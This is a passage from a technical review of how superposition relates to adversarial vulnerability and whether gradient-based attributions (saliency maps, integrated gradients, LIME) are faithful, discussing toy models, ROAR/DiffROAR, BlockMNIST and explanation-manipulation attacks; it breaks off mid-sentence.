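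The effect grows as more features share the space. If $n$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared length of a readout's gradient is $n/m$, which is 1.5 for the triangle. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squared length is 5, and the feature being read accounts for only a fifth of that. If the overlaps are about equal in size, an attacker who changes each feature by $\epsilon$ can move the readout by about $21\epsilon$.

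Overlap does not always make a classifier easier to fool, though. Suppose the network picks the class with the largest of the three readouts in the triangle. Each readout equals $1.5\,a_i-0.5\,(a_1+a_2+a_3)$. The second part is the same for all three, so it doesn't affect which readout is largest, and the network always picks the class whose feature is strongest.

With four classes in two dimensions, the overlaps no longer cancel. If the directions for classes 3 and 4 are opposite to those for classes 1 and 2, respectively, the first two readouts are $a_1-a_3$ and $a_2-a_4$. An input with strengths $(0.5,\,0.4,\,0,\,0)$ belongs to class 1. Raising $a_3$ to 0.2 lowers the first readout to 0.3, below the second readout of 0.4, so the network classifies the input as class 2 even though $a_1$ is still the largest strength.

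### Varying the overlap in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features and rebuild it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. They varied how often each feature was zero, because superposition is more useful when features are rarer. They then attacked the networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the damage from the attack more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

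Elhage and colleagues found that gradient attacks often failed on very sparse inputs, because most of the ReLUs were outputting zero and had no slope. They had to compute the attacks from the weights instead. At such an input, the gradient is accurate for a tiny step but doesn't predict the effect of a larger one. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

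Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment in both directions. They trained 30 networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, again varying how rare the features were. They added a little noise before computing each attack to keep the gradient from being zero. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Changing the rarity of the features also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison. They argue that this should weaken the effect they found, since inputs with fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack.

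They then used adversarial training on data with the same range of sparsity. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the robust one. This comparison keeps the data fixed, but adversarial training could also have made the networks robust in other ways, since they were often less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension.

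Vulnerability also depended on how the networks arranged features, and it dipped when they stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this dip. The simple gradient calculation doesn't predict it, because an opposite pair has the gradient $(1,-1)$, which is longer than the triangle's.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved from reconstructing features to classifying inputs. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence, so we can check whether a perturbation has changed the correct label. The network compresses the evidence for $k$ classes into a linear layer with $m$ dimensions.

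They found that PGD perturbations pointed almost exactly where the theory said they should, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. In a linear network, the predicted direction is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, so PGD should find it whether or not the features overlap. Their comparison of different amounts of compression is more informative:

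| Robust accuracy of a network with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In a separate test with one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. Adding classes also brings the runner-up closer to the winner, which may explain part of the decline in the table. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. However, the triangle has superposition and is not vulnerable, so vulnerability also depends on how the features are arranged.

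They also varied which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. When the evidence was uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Transfer rose to 98% when correlations in the data led to nearly the same arrangement in every network. Because these attacks work partly by changing evidence for unrelated classes, the result supports the earlier concern that networks can share a quirk, so successful transfer doesn't prove that every part of a perturbation is predictive.

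### From toy models to image networks

Researchers don't know all the features in an image classifier or their directions, but they can read the class directions from the weights of the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the last one. For each attack, they measured how much the logits changed for classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", for example, also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse".

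On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they shared ten. The high correlation is partly due to the design, because in two dimensions an attack can hardly move toward one class without moving toward or away from most of the others. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, as it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

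If overlap between classes were the main cause of vulnerability, widening the narrow layer should have made the networks more robust. It made almost no difference:

| Dimensions for the ten classes | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, L-infinity budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with more dimensions. But the figures are also evidence against overlap in the last layer as the main cause. With ten dimensions, the class directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.12. Ten directions spread as evenly as possible would average 0.11, and in that arrangement the overlaps cancel as they do in the triangle. Most of the remaining vulnerability must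 therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from overlapping features in earlier layers or fragile patterns in the images.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study earlier layers of four 18-layer networks trained on ImageNet, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from only a few of them at a time. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one feature. The activations of the more robust networks were easier to rebuild with the same number of directions.

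Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But robust networks may instead have simpler activations, which vary mainly along a few directions and would be easier to rebuild even if the overlaps had not changed. The experiment also varied robustness and measured its effect on superposition, so it can't show whether superposition affects robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to alter superposition directly in a real network.

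They also counted the active dictionary features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 on average and PGD images activated 351, as we would expect if attacks slightly change many features at once. But images from a one-step attack activated only 128. The extra activity therefore appears after many steps, so it is weak evidence about the gradient at the original photograph. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, since unusual inputs might activate more features for other reasons.

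### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. It did in the toy experiments, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to explain why. Elimadi used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak in advance, calling the weak ones non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. At the two highest levels, standard training kept all 100. On this account, adversarial training discards fragile features, so the rest can fit with less overlap.

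The design nearly guarantees this result. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack's budget was 10% of the average input's length. When each feature was active 10% of the time, that budget was roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so the attacker could easily erase or forge any weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also barely increased the network's reconstruction error. And because the task was to rebuild the input, these features were not predictive of any label.

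Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that real networks do not always store fewer features after adversarial training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated $p_i$, feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Their number of effective features is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition as $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

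Bereska and colleagues varied the number of classes, the difficulty of the images and the width of the networks. On two-class problems, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, sometimes to twice the number in the standard network. On ten-class problems, it cut the number by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while later ones gained up to four times as many. The gains in the later layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. The researchers conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by removing features if they don't.

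This counts against the idea that every network must store fewer features to become robust. It is weaker evidence that overlap increases, because $F$ depends on how evenly activation is shared, not on the angles between features. A layer of 512 neurons could go from 50 effective features to 100 without needing any overlap. The results also don't contradict those of Gorton and Lewis on ImageNet. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, a network of the same size is more likely to run short of capacity on it than on CIFAR-10, so Bereska and colleagues' account would predict a reduction in effective features.

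A language model showed a similar but small reduction. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, attacking the word vectors of one copy during training to make it robust. The robust copy's activations were 2.65% easier to rebuild. On sentences where the model had to choose between two names, the robust copy used 1,196 active dictionary features and the standard copy used 1,612.

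Elimadi also searched for the smallest set of internal connections that would reproduce this behaviour. Reproducing 95% of it took 2,000 connections in the robust copy and 16,000 in the standard one. But reproducing 70% took 1,000 connections in the robust copy and only 512 in the standard one. Having fewer active features therefore did not always make the network's workings easier to trace.

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) describe a way adversarial training can help that doesn't involve superposition. They analysed data with no more features than dimensions, where the features are at right angles to each other. They proved that standard training of a two-layer ReLU network still leaves a small "dense mixture" of many features in each neuron's weights. The mixture hardly affects ordinary inputs, which contain only a few features at a time, but an attacker can slightly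 change all the features at once. Adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps most of each learned feature.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in two image classifiers, where adversarial training changed the direction of most neurons' weights only a little. They started adversarial training from the standard network's weights, which makes this result more likely. But the theory shows that a gradient containing many unrelated patterns does not prove superposition.

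### Overlap and non-robust features

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, while superposition is a way of storing features in a network, so the two explanations are compatible. A network might store thousands of weak, fragile patterns because each one improves its predictions slightly and rarely interferes with the others. Superposition would then explain how the network stores them and why its gradient mixes so many together.

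But superposition could also make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples even if it uses only robust features. In the example of 100 features in 20 dimensions, suppose each feature has strength 1 when present. An attacker who changes each feature's strength by at most 0.1 cannot erase any of them, but can move a readout by about 2.1, more than enough to reverse it. This is a rival explanation because most of the perturbation would act through features unrelated to the label.

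The formal definition of a non-robust feature does not capture this difference. It counts any function of the input as a feature, so the readout itself qualifies, because it predicts the label on ordinary inputs and fails under attack. Goh's mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one met the definition for the same reason. It is more useful to distinguish cases by whether the fragile part predicts anything.

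The relabelling experiments suggest that adversarial attacks change at least some patterns that help predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis propose that networks can learn from perturbed images because the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This could explain the results with random targets, where a network can learn something from faint traces of robust features. It doesn't explain the results with fixed targets, where a network that relied on robust features would have learned the wrong labels. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on fixed targets still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs, so the attack must have changed some predictive patterns enough to outweigh the visible object.

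Superposition isn't necessary for fragility either. The Gaussian classifier with weights $(1,100)$ has its two features in separate coordinates, so they don't overlap, but a small step can still make it misclassify an input.

The clearest test of the two explanations would remove the overlap between a network's features while keeping the features themselves the same. The network should become much more robust if overlap is the main cause, but stay easy to fool if the cause is its reliance on fragile patterns. The experiment that came closest widened the last layer of the vision transformers, which stayed easy to fool, but it did not control overlap in earlier layers.

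Researchers could run a weaker test with existing tools by using a sparse autoencoder to find which features a perturbation changes, then checking whether those features predict the target class on new photographs. If the attack uses non-robust features, most of the changed features should predict the class. If it uses interference, many should be unrelated to the class and affect its logit only because their directions overlap with the one the network uses to compute it. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations would make a good comparison, since they contain almost no predictive pattern.

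## Tests of whether gradient explanations show what a model uses

A gradient that mixes many overlapping features could look like static and still accurately describe what a network responds to. Step 4 of the pessimistic argument is that all explanations built from gradients or local linearisations should be dismissed, so testing it means checking whether these explanations are faithful to what the network uses. The answer depends partly on the method, because some methods use the gradient at a single input and others average over large changes to the input.

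### Five explanation methods

Each of these methods starts from the score $f(x)$ of one class, usually its logit, and gives each part of the input a number, called an attribution, meant to express how much that part contributed to the score.

| Method | Attribution | Where the method evaluates the network |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | $\left\lvert \partial f(x)/\partial x_i \right\rvert$ | At the input only |
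| Gradient times input | $x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$ | At the input only |
| SmoothGrad | $\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\partial f(x+\xi_k)/\partial x_i$ | At $n$ copies of the input with random noise $\xi_k$ |
| Integrated gradients | $(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$ | Along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the input |
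| LIME | $w_j$, the coefficient of patch $j$ in a linear model | At copies of the image with random patches hidden |

LIME fits its linear model by weighted regression. If $s_{kj}$ is 1 when patch $j$ is visible in the altered copy $z_k$ and 0 when it is hidden, LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k\Big(f(z_k)-b-\sum_j w_j s_{kj}\Big)^2$$

where the weight $\pi_k$ is larger for copies closer to the original image.

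A network with one input shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose its output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1, and we want to explain the output at $x=2$. The curve is flat there, so the saliency map and gradient times input both give 0. SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, gives about 0.02, because few noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, the full change in output between the baseline and the input. LIME also gives 1, because hiding the input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

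Adding the fast, shallow ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret describe can change the saliency map from 0 to as much as 10. It hardly changes integrated gradients or LIME, and SmoothGrad averages it away if it uses enough copies. A fact about the gradient at one point therefore bears directly on saliency maps and gradient times input, but may have almost no bearing on the other three methods.

This weakens the objection Woods and colleagues raised against LIME. LIME summarises how hiding whole patches of an image changes a model's output. It can do that correctly and still fail to predict the effect of a tiny adversarial perturbation spread over all the patches.

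Averaging gradients can also miss inputs that matter. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, give the example $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$, explained at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Both inputs matter, because setting either one alone to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. But the gradient is zero all along the straight path between the two points, so integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of 0. Cai and colleagues suggest averaging over several paths, but that would not help here if the scores keep their signs. The two inputs play identical roles and the output is the same at both points, so any method that treats the inputs alike and whose scores add up to the change in output must give both of them 0.

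### Can an explanation be both faithful and recognisable?

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A faithful explanation would have to include those features, and people don't recognise them. If this is right, a noisy gradient map may be accurate, and we should suspect that a clean map of a standard network leaves out features the network uses.

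Ilyas and colleagues inferred this from experiments on training data and didn't test any explanations. The claim is most convincing for explanations that have to display the pattern a model uses, but a heat map only marks locations. If a classifier relies on a faint texture on a dog's nose, a map that marks the nose is faithful about the location and easy to read, even if nobody can see which texture matters.

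A faithful map can also look wrong because the network relies on the wrong features. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) points out that if a detector of AI-generated images relies on a shortcut, any attribution becomes "a faithful map of the wrong cause". Someone who rejected the map because it marks the wrong part of the image would miss the shortcut.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers define it in ways that aren't equivalent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. One common measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the network's output after removing the features with the highest scores. Another, sufficiency, is the drop when only those features remain. Suppose a network answers "yes" if either of two features is present, and both are. Removing one doesn't change the answer, so that feature looks unimportant. But keeping only that feature doesn't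 change the answer either, so it also looks like a complete explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise finds that such measures disagree.

### Randomising weights and removing pixels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputed the explanation. If the map looks the same as before, it can't be showing what the network learned. They also ran a test with networks trained on random labels. According to Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, plain input gradients passed these tests, but several methods that produce better-looking maps failed, including gradient times input and integrated gradients. The image is a factor in the formulas for those two methods, so its outlines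 can remain visible whatever the weights are.

Failing this check is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that a map can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to the network. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced a stricter test, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Kim and colleagues used this test on adversarially trained networks. It removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the explanation ranked the pixels well, accuracy should fall sharply. Retraining matters because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may fail on them for that reason alone. Many popular methods, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

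### Do large gradients mark useful pixels?

Shah and colleagues tested the assumption behind saliency maps, which is that input values with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than those with smaller ones. ROAR alone can't settle this, since it examines only the pixels at the top of the ranking. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the top with the bottom:

1. Train a network on the original images and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the logit gradient for the predicted class.
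2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each dataset and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.

Their score is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k)$$

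A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients predict the label better than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues used fully connected networks with two hidden layers for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNets with 50 and 18 layers for the other two datasets. ImageNet-10 contains 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes.

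| Dataset | DiffROAR with standard training | DiffROAR with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Positive for every $k$ below 100% | Positive and much higher |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | About the same as a random ranking for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Generally positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Generally positive |

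The SVHN result shows that the gradients of standard networks can pass this test. Adversarial training raised the SVHN score by a further 10 to 30 percentage points when 10% of the pixels were kept. Training with larger adversarial budgets gave higher scores on all four datasets.

Whether the scores are negative depends on the network's design. In tests of three other designs at $k=20\%$, the gradients of standard networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while those of adversarially trained networks scored about 15 for each design. Loss gradients gave similar results to logit gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, so the freedom to shift all the logits together can't explain the scores.

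DiffROAR can be negative even when the gradients are faithful. Suppose we raise the weight on the useless third coordinate of the three-coordinate Gaussian classifier from 100 to 101, so the gradient becomes $(1,100,101)$. If we keep only one coordinate, the top-ranked one gives 50% accuracy and the bottom-ranked one gives 84.1%, so DiffROAR is −34 points. But the classifier is linear, so its gradient describes it exactly.

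The score is negative because the gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if an input value changed slightly, while DiffROAR measures how well the values predict the label. Both differ from contribution, which is how much a value added to the output for a particular input. For a typical positive input, the three coordinates contribute about 1, 10 and plus or minus 1. A network full of fragile quirks could therefore fail Shah and colleagues' test even if its gradient were perfectly accurate. The test does show that people shouldn't read a large gradient as a sign that a pixel is informative.

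Adversarial training also produces a different network, so the better scores afterward don't describe the original one. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks have sparser saliency maps, which change less when someone adds noise to the image. But a stable map isn't necessarily faithful. Shah and colleagues point out that an explanation that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable and useless.

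### Digits in a known place

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which they could be nearly sure which pixels a network uses. Each image consists of two square blocks, a signal block and a null block, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains the same pattern of lines in every image.

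Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues set the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradients mark the places where digits appear in other images, as well as the digit in the current image. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. The gradients of standard networks trained on these images highlighted the digit and little of the lower block, which is consistent with feature leakage. The difference between the two datasets also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. They also ruled out the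 possibility that the stray gradients were left over from the random starting weights, because on four image datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients, which averages them along a path to the input, also leaked, so averaging in these ways doesn't prevent leakage. Three other methods leaked too, including occlusion, which covers small patches of the input and uses no gradients.

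Whether leakage makes a gradient unfaithful depends on what the gradient is supposed to explain. If digit-like strokes in the null block would change the network's output, a large gradient there correctly describes the network's sensitivity. But it is the wrong answer if the question is what in this image led to this label, which is what most users want to know. Shah and colleagues say the effect seems natural in hindsight, but warn that people could easily conclude that the meaningless pattern of lines was important.

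### Why the gradient marks empty places

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. Each input has $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal $y\,u^*$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains noise of length at most $\eta$, so the last $d/2$ blocks contain only noise.

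The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and unlimited width. An earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach shows that if gradient descent converges on such a network, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier. This is a classifier that makes its lowest score for a correct label as high as possible, for a fixed total size of the weights. Shah and colleagues proved that, if $\eta<1/(10d)$, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient at every input has two properties:

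- It has the same nonzero length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks.
- It is zero in each of the last $d/2$ blocks.

The gradient thus correctly leaves out the blocks that never matter, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in the current input.

The simplest case has ten single-number blocks and no noise, so an input is all zeros except for a $+1$ or $-1$ in one of the first five positions. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier is

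$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-s+1),\qquad s=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

When $s$ is between $-1$ and 1, this equals $2s$, so all five positions have the same slope wherever the signal is. The weights are equal because replacing two unequal weights with their average would keep the average score the same but shorten the weight vector, leaving room to scale everything up. Frei and colleagues found a similar sum over many patterns in networks trained on clusters.

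Adding the positions together also makes the classifier fragile. An attacker who shifts each of the five values by just over 0.2 changes the sign of $s$. Shah and colleagues couldn't derive the result of adversarial training, but they conjectured that it has this form:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i-1)\big]$$

In this classifier, each neuron stays off unless its own input value exceeds $1/3$ in absolute value. At an input with a 1 in the third position, the gradient is 3 there and zero everywhere else. This classifier also labels every input correctly, and it withstands any shift below 0.4. The conjecture remains unproven, but results from trained networks with 10,000 neurons were consistent with it. Standard training gave all five positions equal gradients, while adversarial training against shifts of up to 0.35 gave a large gradient only at the signal.

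In this simplified problem, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both get the right answer, even for the standard classifier, because the other four positions are zero and therefore receive scores of zero. The raw gradient contains the needed information about the network, but it measures sensitivity to each input, and multiplying by the input converts that into the input's contribution. In BlockMNIST, the null block contains bright lines, so multiplication doesn't remove the stray gradient there. The positive and negative scores in that block may largely cancel, since blanking it hardly changed any predictions, but a map of their absolute values would still highlight the block.

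### What a new network can learn from the mask

Retraining tests, including ROAR and DiffROAR, can mislead because the shape of the removed region can reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and the tester removes it. A new network trained on the altered images can still classify them correctly from the position of the removed region, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

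They separated the two sources of information with an identity. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after removal, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The term on the left determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself. The third would offset it, but it falls to zero when the mask is easy to see in the image, as it is when every removed pixel gets the same value.

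To find out how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 masks without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The masks came from explanations of a network that had seen each photograph, so they could reveal that network's prediction as well as the object's shape.

Rong and colleagues then filled the holes left by removed pixels with a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise, to make the holes harder to detect. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. The two rankings were unrelated when the holes had a fixed fill value (a rank correlation of −0.01), but had a correlation of 0.61 with the new filling. The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had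 correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal.

Shah and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with random noise in place of zeros and got the same results. The masks could still leak information, because a new network could learn to recognise patches of noise too. The top and bottom masks may also leak different amounts, so the exact DiffROAR scores on photographs are uncertain. The BlockMNIST result doesn't have this problem, since it needed no retraining on masked images.

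Cai and colleagues reproduced ROAR's result that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all do worse than random, but they found a different fault in the test. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive scores first and leaves those with large negative scores, which can be very informative. For example, a feature that dogs share with wolves might count against "dog" but still help a new network recognize dogs. When Cai and colleagues kept the highest-scoring features and removed the rest, integrated gradients did best on all three small datasets.

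This explains some of ROAR's bad results, but not the negative DiffROAR scores, because Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign. Cai and colleagues also argue that their test is good because integrated gradients performs best on it, as theory predicts. This argument is partly circular if the test is meant to check that theory. On a vision transformer called SwinT, integrated gradients did about as well as random ranking even in Cai and colleagues' improved tests.

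Retraining tests give high scores to explanations that pick out informative pixels, whether or not the original network used those pixels. The same weakness limited Kim and colleagues' results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that processing an explanation further can improve its ROAR score while removing all its information about the network.

Tests without retraining also have weaknesses. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of explanation methods depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map, can score higher than leading methods on existing measures.

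### Networks with known answers

Another approach is to build networks whose workings are known in advance. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each follows a simple rule. They compared the attributions with correct values, which they calculated by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. The table gives the mean squared error, where 0 is perfect.

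| Rule built into the network | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the inputs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One input changes the weight of another | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| An input matters when it is zero | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Gradient-based explanations are exact for some rules and badly wrong for others. For instance, gradient times input always gives zero to an input that is zero, even if that zero decides the answer. However, the comparison favours methods that measure the effect of moving away from a baseline, because Lee and colleagues defined the correct values that way.

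They also trained standard networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background carried no information about the label, a convolutional network's attributions fell mostly on the shape (95.5% for gradient times input and 94.9% for integrated gradients). When certain backgrounds went with certain shapes, about half of the attribution moved to the background. This change probably reflects what the second network had learned to use, even though its maps would look worse to people. For a vision transformer with uninformative backgrounds, only about 70% of the attribution fell on the shape. The explanations could be at fault, but the transformer was only 81.8% accurate, so it may really have relied on irrelevant background.

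Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, obtained a more worrying result with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of the same data:

- A translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the label.
- The watermark appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it didn't help.
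- No picture had a watermark.

The networks in the first group did use the watermark. Their performance, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, fell from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark stopped being informative. Clark and colleagues then applied five explanation methods, including integrated gradients, to all the networks and measured how much importance each map gave to the watermarked area.

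All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't depend on any network.

Some of this highlighting could be accurate, since the networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark influenced them. But the networks from the second group performed almost equally well with and without watermarks, and their maps still highlighted the watermark. These maps are easy to recognise, but they mislead anyone who takes them as evidence of a shortcut.

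One possible cause is that the integrated gradients formula multiplies the averaged gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, brighter pixels get larger scores for the same gradient. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark received much less importance when they encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. The five methods did not include plain input gradients, which are not multiplied by this distance.

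## Changing an explanation without changing the prediction

An ordinary adversarial example changes a network's prediction. Researchers can also search for a small change to the input that alters the explanation but not the prediction. Such changes are easy to find, so two photographs that look identical and get the same label can have very different explanations. This seems to support step 4 of the pessimistic argument, that gradient explanations have no meaning.

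### Perturbing the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set up the attack as a constrained search. If $I(x)$ is the explanation of an image and $D$ measures how much two explanations differ, the attacker solves

$$\max_\delta\ D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{and the same predicted label}$$

They attacked saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between a network's output and its output on a reference image back through the layers. Some attacks lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels. Others moved the map's centre of mass, or concentrated the scores in a region the attacker chose. By changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range, they moved the highlighted area in a photograph of a trailer truck from the truck to a cloud above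 it, and the network still labelled the picture correctly.

They ran the first two kinds of attack on 512 ImageNet photographs and compared the maps before and after, measuring the rank correlation across all pixels and the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that stayed in the top 1,000. Random noise of the same size cut that share to below 30% on average for all three methods. The attacks changed the maps far more, though those from integrated gradients changed the least.

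For many uses, noise matters less than the overlap figure suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps. A noisy map could still be used to check whether the network responds to the truck, but not to read off individual pixels.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, steered explanations toward a picture of their choice. Given a target map $h^t$, they used gradient descent to find an image $x'$ that minimises

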